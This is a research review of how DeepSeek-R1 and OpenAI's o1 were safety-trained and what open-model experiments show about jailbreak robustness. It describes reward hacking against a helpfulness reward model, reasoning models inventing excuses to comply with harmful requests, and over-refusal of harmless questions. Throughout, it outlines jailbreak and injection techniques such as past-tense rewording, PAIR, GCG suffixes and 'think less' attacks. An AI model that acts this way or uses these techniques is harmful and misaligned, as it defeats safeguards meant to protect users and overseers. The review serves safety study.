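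The collection in the third stage was mostly mathematics and code:

| Subject | Examples | Share of examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 |

The general examples were much shorter than the others, so they made up only about 6% of the text. DeepSeek described them as including writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. It reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for these examples. That data may have included refusals, but DeepSeek did not say whether it did.

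For some of these general tasks, DeepSeek had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer. The most important principle was that this reasoning should start with who the user is, what situation they are in and what they need, including needs they have not stated. People then checked the results.

R1 learned from examples of careful thought about a request, but as DeepSeek describes them, these examples were about how to satisfy the user, while OpenAI's were about whether its policy allowed the model to help. Zhou and colleagues read R1's chains of thought and found that R1 sometimes identified a danger and then followed the user's instructions anyway. This may be connected to the difference in training examples, but DeepSeek did not test that.

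### The safety reward in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek gave R1 safety training, although people often claim it did not. It gave none to R1-Zero. For the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek built a safety reward model, which scores how safe a response is. It trained this model to distinguish safe from unsafe responses, using 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" according to its guidelines.

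DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. V3 compared each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. During R1's training, each general question belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and R1's response received only the corresponding reward.

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only R1's final answer, but its safety reward model also scored the chain of thought. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from its judge. Scoring R1's chain of thought for safety should have discouraged it from writing harmful text there, yet DeepSeek and Zhou et al. both later found that R1's chains of thought were less safe than its answers. The safety reward was apparently too weak, or covered too few kinds of request, to prevent this.

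DeepSeek used both rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps. It explained that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the reward model without doing what its developers want. It published a graph of one case where the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

In that case R1 was exploiting the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek did not report any exploitation of the safety model, but it introduced and limited the two rewards together, so the problem with helpfulness seems to have shortened the safety training too. DeepSeek did not explain why it didn't continue with the safety reward alone. Cost was probably not the obstacle, since DeepSeek put the total cost of training R1 from V3-Base, including R1-Zero, at only $294,000.

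A rough calculation suggests that R1 practised on only about 1,000 to 2,000 harmlessness questions. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step in the earlier reinforcement learning and said it kept most of the settings for the final stage. If it kept this one, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, which had to include mathematics, code, science and logic as well as general requests. DeepSeek had 12,000 harmlessness questions available, along with 66,000 about helpfulness and at least 80,000 on the other subjects. R1 saw about 1,000 harmlessness questions if DeepSeek drew from all of these in proportion to their numbers, or about 2,000 if it drew only from the helpfulness and harmlessness sets. DeepSeek did not publish the real mixture, so the number could be higher or lower.

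Even so, 400 steps can change a model a lot. During the final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The helpfulness reward probably accounts for much of this improvement, and it was used for only as long as the safety reward. The short duration alone therefore doesn't explain why R1 remained so easy to jailbreak.

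DeepSeek reported scores on 21 measures for R1-Zero, for R1 and for three versions in between. None of them measures safety. A jailbreak score from just before the final stage would have shown how much the safety reward helped.

DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, so they never received the safety reward. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1 was much safer than all the distilled models on plain harmful requests, but on jailbreaks its score fell within their range. The safety reward may have taught R1 to refuse obvious requests but not disguised ones, though differences in size and starting point between R1 and the distilled models could also explain the results.

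### The two recipes side by side

The main differences are these:

| | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for safety training | Reasoning model trained only to be helpful | Model fine-tuned mainly on mathematics and code |
| Content of the safety rules in the training examples | Yes | None described |
| Examples of reasoning about the rules | Yes | None described |
| Source of the safety reward | Judge with access to the specification | Reward model trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels |
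| What the reward covered | Answer only | Chain of thought and answer |
| Timing of the safety reward | Reinforcement learning after safety fine-tuning | Last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage |
| Amount of safety data | Not disclosed | 12,000 questions available; number used not disclosed |

DeepSeek did have written safety standards, but it described putting their text only into its filter's prompt, not into R1's training examples.

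The order of training may also matter. GRPO trains a model by comparing the responses within a group. If a jailbreak draws 16 equally unsafe responses, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. The model therefore has to refuse at least occasionally for reinforcement learning to make refusals more common. OpenAI's fine-tuning examples would have supplied such refusals before it introduced the reward, and this may be what OpenAI meant by a strong prior. DeepSeek described no such step. This explanation is tentative because OpenAI did not name the algorithm it used for o1.

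### Which differences cannot be separated

The two companies' accounts cannot show whether o1 benefited more from knowing the rules or from practising how to reason about them, because OpenAI used the same fine-tuning data to teach both and DeepSeek mentions neither when describing its data.

They also cannot separate the effects of the training method from those of the amount of training. OpenAI might have given o1 many times more safety examples than DeepSeek gave R1. In that case, a simple reward for safe answers might have worked nearly as well as deliberative alignment if DeepSeek had trained R1 with it for longer.

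DeepSeek did not say whether the 12,000 harmlessness questions in its safety data included jailbreaks. If they were all plain requests, that could explain why R1's rate of unsafe responses was moderate on plain questions but very high on jailbreaks. However, DeepSeek used a similar mix of prompts for V3, which did much better than R1 in the company's own jailbreak test. That result counts against this explanation, but other studies found V3 no more robust than R1.

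The judges that scored responses during training also differed. R1's was a reward model trained on labels, which may misjudge a response unlike any it has seen and so reward R1 for something harmful. The judge for o1 could consult the safety policy, so it might make fewer such mistakes. Neither company published a test of how well its judge handled jailbreaks.

OpenAI and DeepSeek also started with different base models and training data, and OpenAI may have had filters around o1 when outsiders tested it. In the o1 system card, OpenAI credited reasoning with helping the model follow the company's policies. But R1 could also reason, scoring about as well as o1 on mathematics, so the ability to reason was clearly not enough to make a model resist jailbreaks.

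To separate these causes, researchers need to train the same model in several ways, changing one thing at a time. They have since tried this with open models, and their results complicate OpenAI's account. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved safety more than fine-tuning alone. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that training on reasoning that cites explicit rules can teach a model to link memorised rules rigidly with refusal. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after this kind of training to the base model.

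## What do training experiments on open models show about the cause?

Training experiments on open models suggest that differences in safety training explain more of the spread in scores than reasoning does. Training a model to reason on harmless math and code problems often makes it comply with requests it used to refuse. Adding 50 to 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety restores most of the refusals, though jailbreaks still succeed more often than plain requests.

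Researchers can train two copies of an open model in different ways and send both the same requests, though not all of the published experiments are this well controlled. Comparing the scores of o1 and R1 could not have identified the cause, because those two models differ in too many ways.

### Reasoning training and plain requests

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared nine open reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained mostly on mathematics, science or code. Yong and Bach sent both groups StrongREJECT's 313 requests with no jailbreak added. The reasoning models gave harmful responses to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for their counterparts.

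The grading was strict. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful, including mostly unhelpful answers with one useful detail. A more lenient grader would probably have found a smaller gap. Yong and Bach also limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens, far fewer than these models normally use.

The clearest case is s1.1, a set of Qwen2.5 chat models fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples of reasoning about science problems and puzzles. The Qwen2.5 models already had safety training, but the 7B version of s1.1 gave harmful responses to 80.2% of the StrongREJECT requests. Nothing in the training data encouraged this. Yong and Bach searched it for the excuses that the models later gave for complying, such as that a request was hypothetical, and found none of the common ones.

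In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared chat models with reasoning models of the same size, from 1.5B to 14B, made by reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, or distillation from a stronger model. Of the three kinds of reasoning model, they measured refusals only for the distilled ones. On a set of harmful requests called HADES, 80% of the chat models' responses were safe, compared with 20% of the distilled models' responses.

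For the other two methods, the evidence is about a related behaviour, writing toxic text. When Kini and colleagues asked models to continue offensive text, the average toxicity score (out of 100) was 17.7 for the chat models, 20.3 for the distilled models, 31.4 for those trained by reinforcement learning and 41.9 for the fine-tuned ones. Telling the fine-tuned models not to write anything toxic lowered their score by only one point.

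Some scores improved after reasoning training. The distilled Qwen 7B scored 15.7 for toxicity, about half its chat counterpart's 32.6. When the prompt contained examples that encouraged disclosing personal information, the distilled models disclosed it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models.

### The distilled models' starting point

Comparing a distilled model with a chat model of the same size can be misleading. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) explain in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek made its distilled 7B and 8B models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are not the chat versions. They add that the distilled models have no documented safety training. Many of the missing refusals may therefore never have been there for reasoning training to remove.

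The distilled 70B model is an exception because DeepSeek started from a Llama chat model. However, the results of Jiang and colleagues conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues on whether the distilled model became less safe.

The label "reinforcement learning" is also doubtful for some of the models that Kini and colleagues tested. Two of the three they list under that method are 4B models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the 8B model in that family learned to reason by distillation, without reinforcement learning, and the same may be true of the 4B models.

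The chat and distilled models are still worth comparing on jailbreaks. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, tested both kinds at five sizes, with Llama Guard as the grader. These are the percentages of safe responses (the 8B models are Llama and the others Qwen):

| Size | StrongREJECT, chat | StrongREJECT, distilled | WildJailbreak, chat | WildJailbreak, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
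| 1.5B | 92.3 | 18.2 | 60.4 | 53.2 |
| 7B | 95.5 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| 8B | 99.0 | 59.1 | 73.2 | 53.2 |
| 14B | 99.0 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| 32B | 99.4 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 58.4 |

On plain requests, the distilled models scored 46 points lower on average than the chat models. The gap was only 10 points on jailbreaks, because the chat models already gave unsafe responses to between 27% and 43% of those prompts. Ordinary safety training had taught the chat models to refuse obvious requests but left them vulnerable to disguised ones. Similarly, most studies found R1 less safe than V3 on plain requests, but they split evenly on which was safer on jailbreaks.

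### When refusals survive

Alibaba's QwQ shows that a chat model can learn to reason and still refuse harmful requests. Alibaba built QwQ-32B-Preview from the 32B chat model in the table above. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it scored only 2 points lower than that model on StrongREJECT and 6 points lower on WildJailbreak, even though the researchers also counted harmful text in its chain of thought. However, Alibaba may have added safety data.

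There is also evidence that reinforcement learning does less damage than fine-tuning. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct this way on school-level maths problems and compared it with two models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same chat model on examples of reasoning. They also tested several 7B models. They found that this kind of reinforcement learning maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful requests, 1,418 in all.

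They also gave a mathematical argument for why it might. They treat a response as following one of several possible paths of reasoning, each with its own chance of earning the reward and of being safe. Training changes the probabilities like this:

new probability of a path ∝ old probability × e^(chance of reward / β)

The parameter β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose a model has two equally likely paths, one always safe and the other always unsafe. If training rewards both equally often, each stays at 50%. If it rewards only the unsafe path and β is 1, that path becomes 2.7 times as likely as the safe one, and the share of safe responses falls to 27%. Safety changes only if it is correlated with reward. On a harmful request, a reward for correct maths goes to neither path, so in theory it should leave refusals unchanged.

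The argument treats each request separately, but a model uses the same weights for every request, so training on maths can change how it responds to requests outside the training data. Yong and Bach found evidence of this in UniReason, a 14B model whose developers used only reinforcement learning, on 47,000 maths problems. It too generated excuses for complying with harmful requests. Cho and colleagues stopped their training early and penalised large changes, which may be why their models stayed safe.

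### Where in the process refusal fails

Yong and Bach call it "self-jailbreaking" when a model invents a reason to comply in its chain of thought. For example, a user asks how to steal customers' card details, and the model supposes that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences. Such reasons appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model, so they explain only some of the failures.

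The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether each StrongREJECT request was safe, the models' answers were correct 95% to 99% of the time. Zhou and colleagues had seen similar behavior in the full R1.

To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach measured two signals inside the model, one associated with compliance and the other with judging a request harmful. In 102 cases they had checked by hand, the excuse raised the compliance signal by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness signal by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until no excuse remained, the new sentence barely changed either signal. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal after an excuse, the model refused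 more often.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point at which a model settles on refusing. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and tested four models: the distilled Llama 8B, the distilled Qwen 7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Each model generated five chains of thought for each prompt, then five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain of thought agreed much more than answers that followed different ones, so the chain of thought influences whether a model refuses.

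They then selected 32 prompts each for the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS-20B whose outcomes depended heavily on the chain of thought. By restarting each chain after every sentence, they could see when the outcome became fixed. In the distilled Llama, this often happened after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences that meant nearly the same thing led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same two sentences had a similar effect on the distilled Qwen, so both models may have learned the pattern from R1.

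In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually. OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment, so the result fits the idea that the method teaches a model to weigh a request before deciding. But the two models also differ in size, design and training data, and the 32 prompts were not typical.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a failure at the other end of the chain of thought. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In models with poor safety scores, including the distilled ones, the predicted chance of refusal rose while the model was thinking and then stayed high, but fell sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the chain of thought. Safer models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model and Qwen3's thinking model, showed little or no drop.

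Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current token. Disabling 3% of these heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%. The researchers cautioned that disabling heads can also damage a model's other abilities.

A model seems unlikely to settle on complying in its first sentence and still intend to refuse until its last, so the probe may not have measured intention. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harmful subjects instead of refusals. If so, the high plateau shows that the model recognises the request as harmful, as Yong and Bach also found, and the model may have been heading towards compliance all along.

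### Repairing refusals with 1,000 examples

Wang and colleagues tested whether a small set of safety examples could repair the distilled models. They built their dataset, STAR-1, much as OpenAI built the fine-tuning data for deliberative alignment:

1. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category.
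3. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with the relevant policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of categories and sources.

They fine-tuned five distilled models on the requests and R1's responses, leaving out the policies. They did no reinforcement learning. The safety score is the average percentage of safe responses on StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildChat and WildJailbreak, and the reasoning score is the average on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge:

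| Size | Safety, before | Safety, after | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 53.2 | 84.8 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 87.6 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 53.2 | 92.8 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 60.0 | 92.8 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 58.4 | 93.6 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

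Training on STAR-1 raised safety scores by an average of 40 percentage points and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1. All five models became safer than their chat counterparts, including on jailbreaks. Some of the JailbreakBench gain may come from overlap, since both JailbreakBench and STAR-1 include requests from HarmBench.

Besides slightly weakening reasoning, training on STAR-1 led models to refuse many harmless questions. Two of the trained models answered an average of only 68.9% of the harmless questions in XSTest, whereas o1 answered 94% in OpenAI's test. Adding harmless examples to the training data raised that average to 78.1% but lowered the safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. STAR-1 made the models cautious, but they remained worse than o1 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

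Even fewer examples can be enough for plain requests. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 used to train s1.1-7B and repeated the training from the original chat model. These are the attack success rates:

| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| StrongREJECT, adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| StrongREJECT, request put in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
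| StrongREJECT, forced opening | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it refused in the end. It remained three to four times as likely to fail under a jailbreak as on a plain request. In a similar test with Llama 8B, training on the full STAR-1 set instead of 50 examples only lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 24.6% to 21.4%. Yong and Bach concluded that the training examples need to include jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

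Yin and colleagues did train on jailbreaks. From 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples, they chose the 700 on which the model's predicted chance of refusal fell most at the end of the chain of thought. Fine-tuning the distilled Qwen 7B on these cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 38% to 6%. Training on all 40,000 cut it to 1%. Both reductions may be smaller on other jailbreaks, because the training and test prompts come from the same collection.

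### Do the safety examples need long reasoning?

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, kept the harmful requests similar and varied the reasoning in the responses. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones, then attacked them with PAIR, a form of automatic rewriting. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, so each request is worth two percentage points. These are PAIR's success rates:

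| Safety examples | Distilled Qwen 7B | Distilled Llama 8B | Qwen3 14B | Distilled Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 82% | 92% | 64% |
| R1's own safe responses | 54% | 58% | 90% | 50% |
| R1's responses, with instructions to refuse firmly | 12% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| Short reasoning by GPT-4o | 16% | 6% | 28% | 4% |
| Checklist of eight kinds of harm | 0% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Refusal with no reasoning | 64% | 50% | 2% | 38% |

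Training on R1's responses helped little, even after a classifier had removed the unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues found that in many of the remaining chains of thought, R1 rejected the harmful request but went back and forth on whether to go along with the jailbreak around it, for example by playing the character the user had asked for. Removing the examples with other faults but keeping these did not lower the average attack success rate. Removing these as well cut it from 45% to 21%.

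Training examples with short reasoning or a simple checklist worked about as well as those with long reasoning. But the three distilled models needed examples with some reasoning. A likely explanation is that the no-reasoning examples taught them to refuse after an empty chain of thought, which they seldom produce on their own. Training Qwen3 14B on the no-reasoning examples almost eliminated successful attacks, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

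Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they deleted the reasoning from STAR-1. Without it, the distilled 1.5B model had an average safety score of 54.1% instead of 90.3%. The loss was smaller for larger models, at 14 points for the 7B and 5 for the 8B.

They also trained three ordinary chat models on both versions. On WildJailbreak, these models gave safe responses 93% to almost 100% of the time after training on refusals alone, compared with 87% to 90% after training on refusals with reasoning. A model can evidently resist these jailbreaks without reasoning, but it needs safety examples written the way it normally responds. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from refusing too much, since STAR-1 contains only harmful requests.

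These results bear on whether o1 benefited more from knowing the rules or from practising how to reason about them. Wang and colleagues argue that citing a policy helps. The 7B model reached an average safety score of 93.3% when trained on 1,000 examples from STAR-1, and 67.1% when trained on the same number from SafeChain, whose chains of thought cite no policy. But the two datasets also differ in their requests, in the model that wrote the responses and in how strictly the researchers selected examples. Training on STAR-1 examples with lower quality scores reduced the figure to 83.9%, so selection accounts for part of the advantage. The short reasoning in Zhang and colleagues' study also worked well, although it came from a general instruction to consider safety, with no policy text.

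### Unsafe behaviour that remains after training

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* examined the effects of this kind of training by using reasoning models as teachers to write safety examples for six small chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Safer teachers did not always produce safer students, and weak teachers could seriously weaken their students. Learning from a distilled 1.5B model cut a 14B student's general ability by about half.

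The student models were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, the models responded safely more than half the time to many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe response the first time. A test that samples one response per prompt would not detect this.

The unsafe responses resembled the student's behaviour before the safety training. When the original and the trained model processed the same response, their internal states were more alike for unsafe responses than for safe ones. Sampling eight responses and keeping the one least like the original model reduced the attack success rate by an average of 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. The method also worked on students that had gone through reinforcement learning, with reductions of 35% and 48%, so reinforcement learning had not removed the old behaviour either.

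This correlation does not prove that the original model caused the unsafe responses. Kini and colleagues found nearly the reverse for models trained only to reason, where those that had moved furthest from their chat counterparts tended to behave worst. The two results are compatible because moving away from the original model makes responses safer when the training is about safety, but can make them less safe when it is not.

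### What this means for o1 and the full R1

Almost all the models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer, while R1 has 671 billion. On plain requests, the gap between the distilled and chat models shrank with size, from 74 points at 1.5B to 25 at 32B. Size mattered much less for jailbreaks.

The experiments on s1.1 are a poor guide to R1. They show that reasoning training can weaken a chat model's existing refusals, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, which would have refused little to begin with. R1 is more like the distilled models, which learned to reason without learning much about when to refuse. Unlike them, R1 was also trained with a safety reward near the end.

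STAR-1 shows that R1 could write sound safety reasoning when given a policy, since R1 wrote all 1,000 examples. A lack of ability was therefore probably not the cause of its weakness on jailbreaks. DeepSeek could have had R1 write similar examples and then fine-tuned R1 on them. This might have helped a good deal, but the evidence comes from much smaller models, and R1 earned full marks on only 6% of the requests.

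The amount of safety data probably doesn't fully explain R1's scores. DeepSeek had 12,000 harmlessness questions available, many more than the 1,000 that made the distilled models safer. The distilled models learned from worked examples, while R1 learned from a reward, which can only reinforce refusals the model already produces. OpenAI used both worked examples and a reward.

The experiments support OpenAI's claim about o1, that training a model to reason about safety makes it harder to jailbreak. They do not show that reasoning was the only way to do this, because chat models trained on plain refusals did at least as well on WildJailbreak. They also reproduce only part of OpenAI's method, because STAR-1 had no reinforcement learning stage. GPT-OSS-20B is the open model closest to o1 in these studies, but Yamaguchi and colleagues could not compare it with a version that lacked the safety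 training.

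## Does thinking longer before answering make a model harder to jailbreak?

Longer thinking made OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack, most clearly when the rule they had to follow was unambiguous. Open reasoning models have shown no similar gain on harmful requests, and several refuse more jailbreaks when they do not think at all.

Most of the experiments below keep the model fixed and change only its inference-time compute, which is the computation it uses while answering, mostly to produce its chain of thought.

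### The argument for more time

*Jailbroken*'s lead author, Alexander Wei, later joined OpenAI's o1 team. In *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk given six weeks after o1-preview came out, Wei (2024) explained why reasoning might fix the failures described in *Jailbroken*. A chat model that receives a harmful request in Base64 has to decode the text, follow the instructions and judge whether the request is safe, all at once. A model with a chain of thought can do these steps one at a time.

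Wei had started from a simpler defence, in which the model writes a response, is prompted again to say whether that response was unsafe, and refuses if it says yes. According to Wei, this helps against most jailbreaks, which suggested that the model could do the checking itself if it had time to reason first.

The argument depends on the model spending the extra time judging the request, but it could equally spend that time working out how to comply. Wei conceded that reasoning cannot resolve ambiguities in a policy, such as how much to say about the ways people committed a crime in the past. Wei cited o1's lead over GPT-4o on StrongREJECT as evidence, but the two models also differ in their safety training.

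### OpenAI's test on o1-preview and o1-mini

Three months later, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They had o1-preview and o1-mini reason for different amounts of time and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

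Many of the tasks did not involve harmful requests. In the maths tasks, the prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked block of text, and the attacker could write almost anything inside that block. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7, so there was no doubt about whether an attack had worked.

| Task | Attacker's aim | Effect of more thinking |
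|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication and harder maths problems | A particular wrong answer | Success usually fell, often towards zero |
| Answering questions from a web page with planted instructions | Make the model output a set word | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| OpenAI's own set of clear-cut rules | Break a rule | Success fell |
| StrongREJECT requests with known jailbreaks | A harmful answer | goodness@0.1 rose almost steadily |
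| StrongREJECT requests with new attacks | A harmful answer | No clear benefit |
| Images altered to mislead the model | A wrong label | Accuracy improved, but many attacks still worked |

One of the maths attacks filled the block with examples of the model obeying the attacker. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate tended to zero as the model thought for longer. When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7, the success rate rose before it fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little thinking the model could not carry out the attacker's instructions, much as its inability to read Base64 had protected GPT-3.5.

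StrongREJECT is the test closest to an ordinary jailbreak benchmark. It combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks, so goodness@0.1 depended on the worst three or four responses to each request. The improvement shows that o1's high score came partly from thinking time. It cannot show how much came from training, because all the models compared had OpenAI's safety training.

The benefit disappeared when a second model rewrote the StrongREJECT requests, using each failure to improve the next attempt. This attacker had up to 25 attempts per request and usually needed only a few, however long o1 thought. Extra thinking also didn't help against requests put in the past tense. When the prompt included many examples, attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time with past-tense requests, compared with less than 5% with the original wording.

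Zaremba and colleagues attribute these exceptions to ambiguity. The attacking model often removed the harmful intent from a request, and o1 then gave an answer that OpenAI's policy may allow but the StrongREJECT grader marked as harmful. One answer described how people used to plagiarise without detection. This explanation is a reasonable defence of o1's judgement, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can word a request ambiguously and may get an equally useful answer.

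OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of compute without telling them which level they faced. At each level they kept going until they had 20 prompts that worked. OpenAI then tried the 80 prompts found at the other levels:

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
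| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the number hardly changed between levels 2 and 4. Prompts from other levels worked about equally often at the top three levels, where the differences are too small to be meaningful. Unlike in the maths tasks, the attackers' success rate did not approach zero, and a determined person can easily make 23 attempts.

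Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" attack, which gets the model to cut its reasoning short and worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They also found that a model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". Raising the compute level helped on average, but at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest thinking than in the typical case.

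### Longer thinking in open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They tested 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including QwQ-32B, several Qwen3 models and distilled versions of R1, but not the full R1. They gave each model a thinking budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens, and made it answer at once if it reached the limit or keep thinking if it tried to stop early.

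They measured robustness as the share of attacks that failed, first from the final answers and then from the chains of thought alone. The figures are approximate:

| Test | Final answers, from 100 to 16,000 tokens | Chain of thought, from 100 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document) | QwQ-32B rose from 35% to 75% | Distilled 14B fell from 90% to below 20% |
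| Prompt extraction (tricking the model into revealing a secret) | QwQ-32B rose from 60% to 80% | Distilled 14B fell by about 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed at about 70% | Reasoning models fell by 20–40% |

Longer thinking helped in the first two tests, where the prompt stated the rule the model had to follow. It did not help with harmful requests, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because they are more ambiguous, which agrees with what OpenAI found. The harmful requests came from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and had no jailbreak added, so this result provides little evidence about disguised requests.

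Even the gain on prompt injection may not hold generally. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that switching on thinking made Alibaba's Qwen-Flash more vulnerable in nearly all the scenarios tested.

### When harmful text in the chain of thought counts

The two columns of results point in opposite directions because a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to write something harmful. Wu and colleagues put this as a formula. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, then for a chain of L tokens:

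chance of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If every token in a chain of thought has at least a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that the chain contains a harmful token is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A constant minimum risk is unrealistic, since harmful text becomes less likely after the chain reaches a refusal. But the chance that the chain contains a harmful token can never fall as the chain grows, because later text cannot remove one that is already there.

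Whether unsafe text in a chain of thought matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who hides instructions in a document wants to change the model's final output, so a chain of thought that only considers those instructions does little damage. An attacker trying to extract a password succeeds if it appears anywhere, including in the chain of thought. When the request is for harmful information, a visible chain of thought can be as useful to the attacker as the answer. R1's HarmBench score fell 23 points when DeepSeek counted its chain of thought.

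Hiding the chain of thought removes much of this risk, but not all of it. Wu and colleagues cite a contest in which people extracted the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it thinks may also do harm before it answers. In a simulation, the robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

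### Thinking switched on and off

Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found that reasoning made models easier to jailbreak. Some of the models have a switch for thinking, so Yang could attack the same model in both modes. Three other models graded each response, and it counted as harmful only if all three agreed. These are the attack success rates for GCG, the optimised-suffix attack:

| Model | AdvBench, thinking off | AdvBench, on | HarmBench, off | HarmBench, on |
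|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.3% | 90.2% | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.6% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.0% | 6.2% | 18.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.8% | 9.2% | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen-Plus (Alibaba, closed) | 0.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 26.7% |
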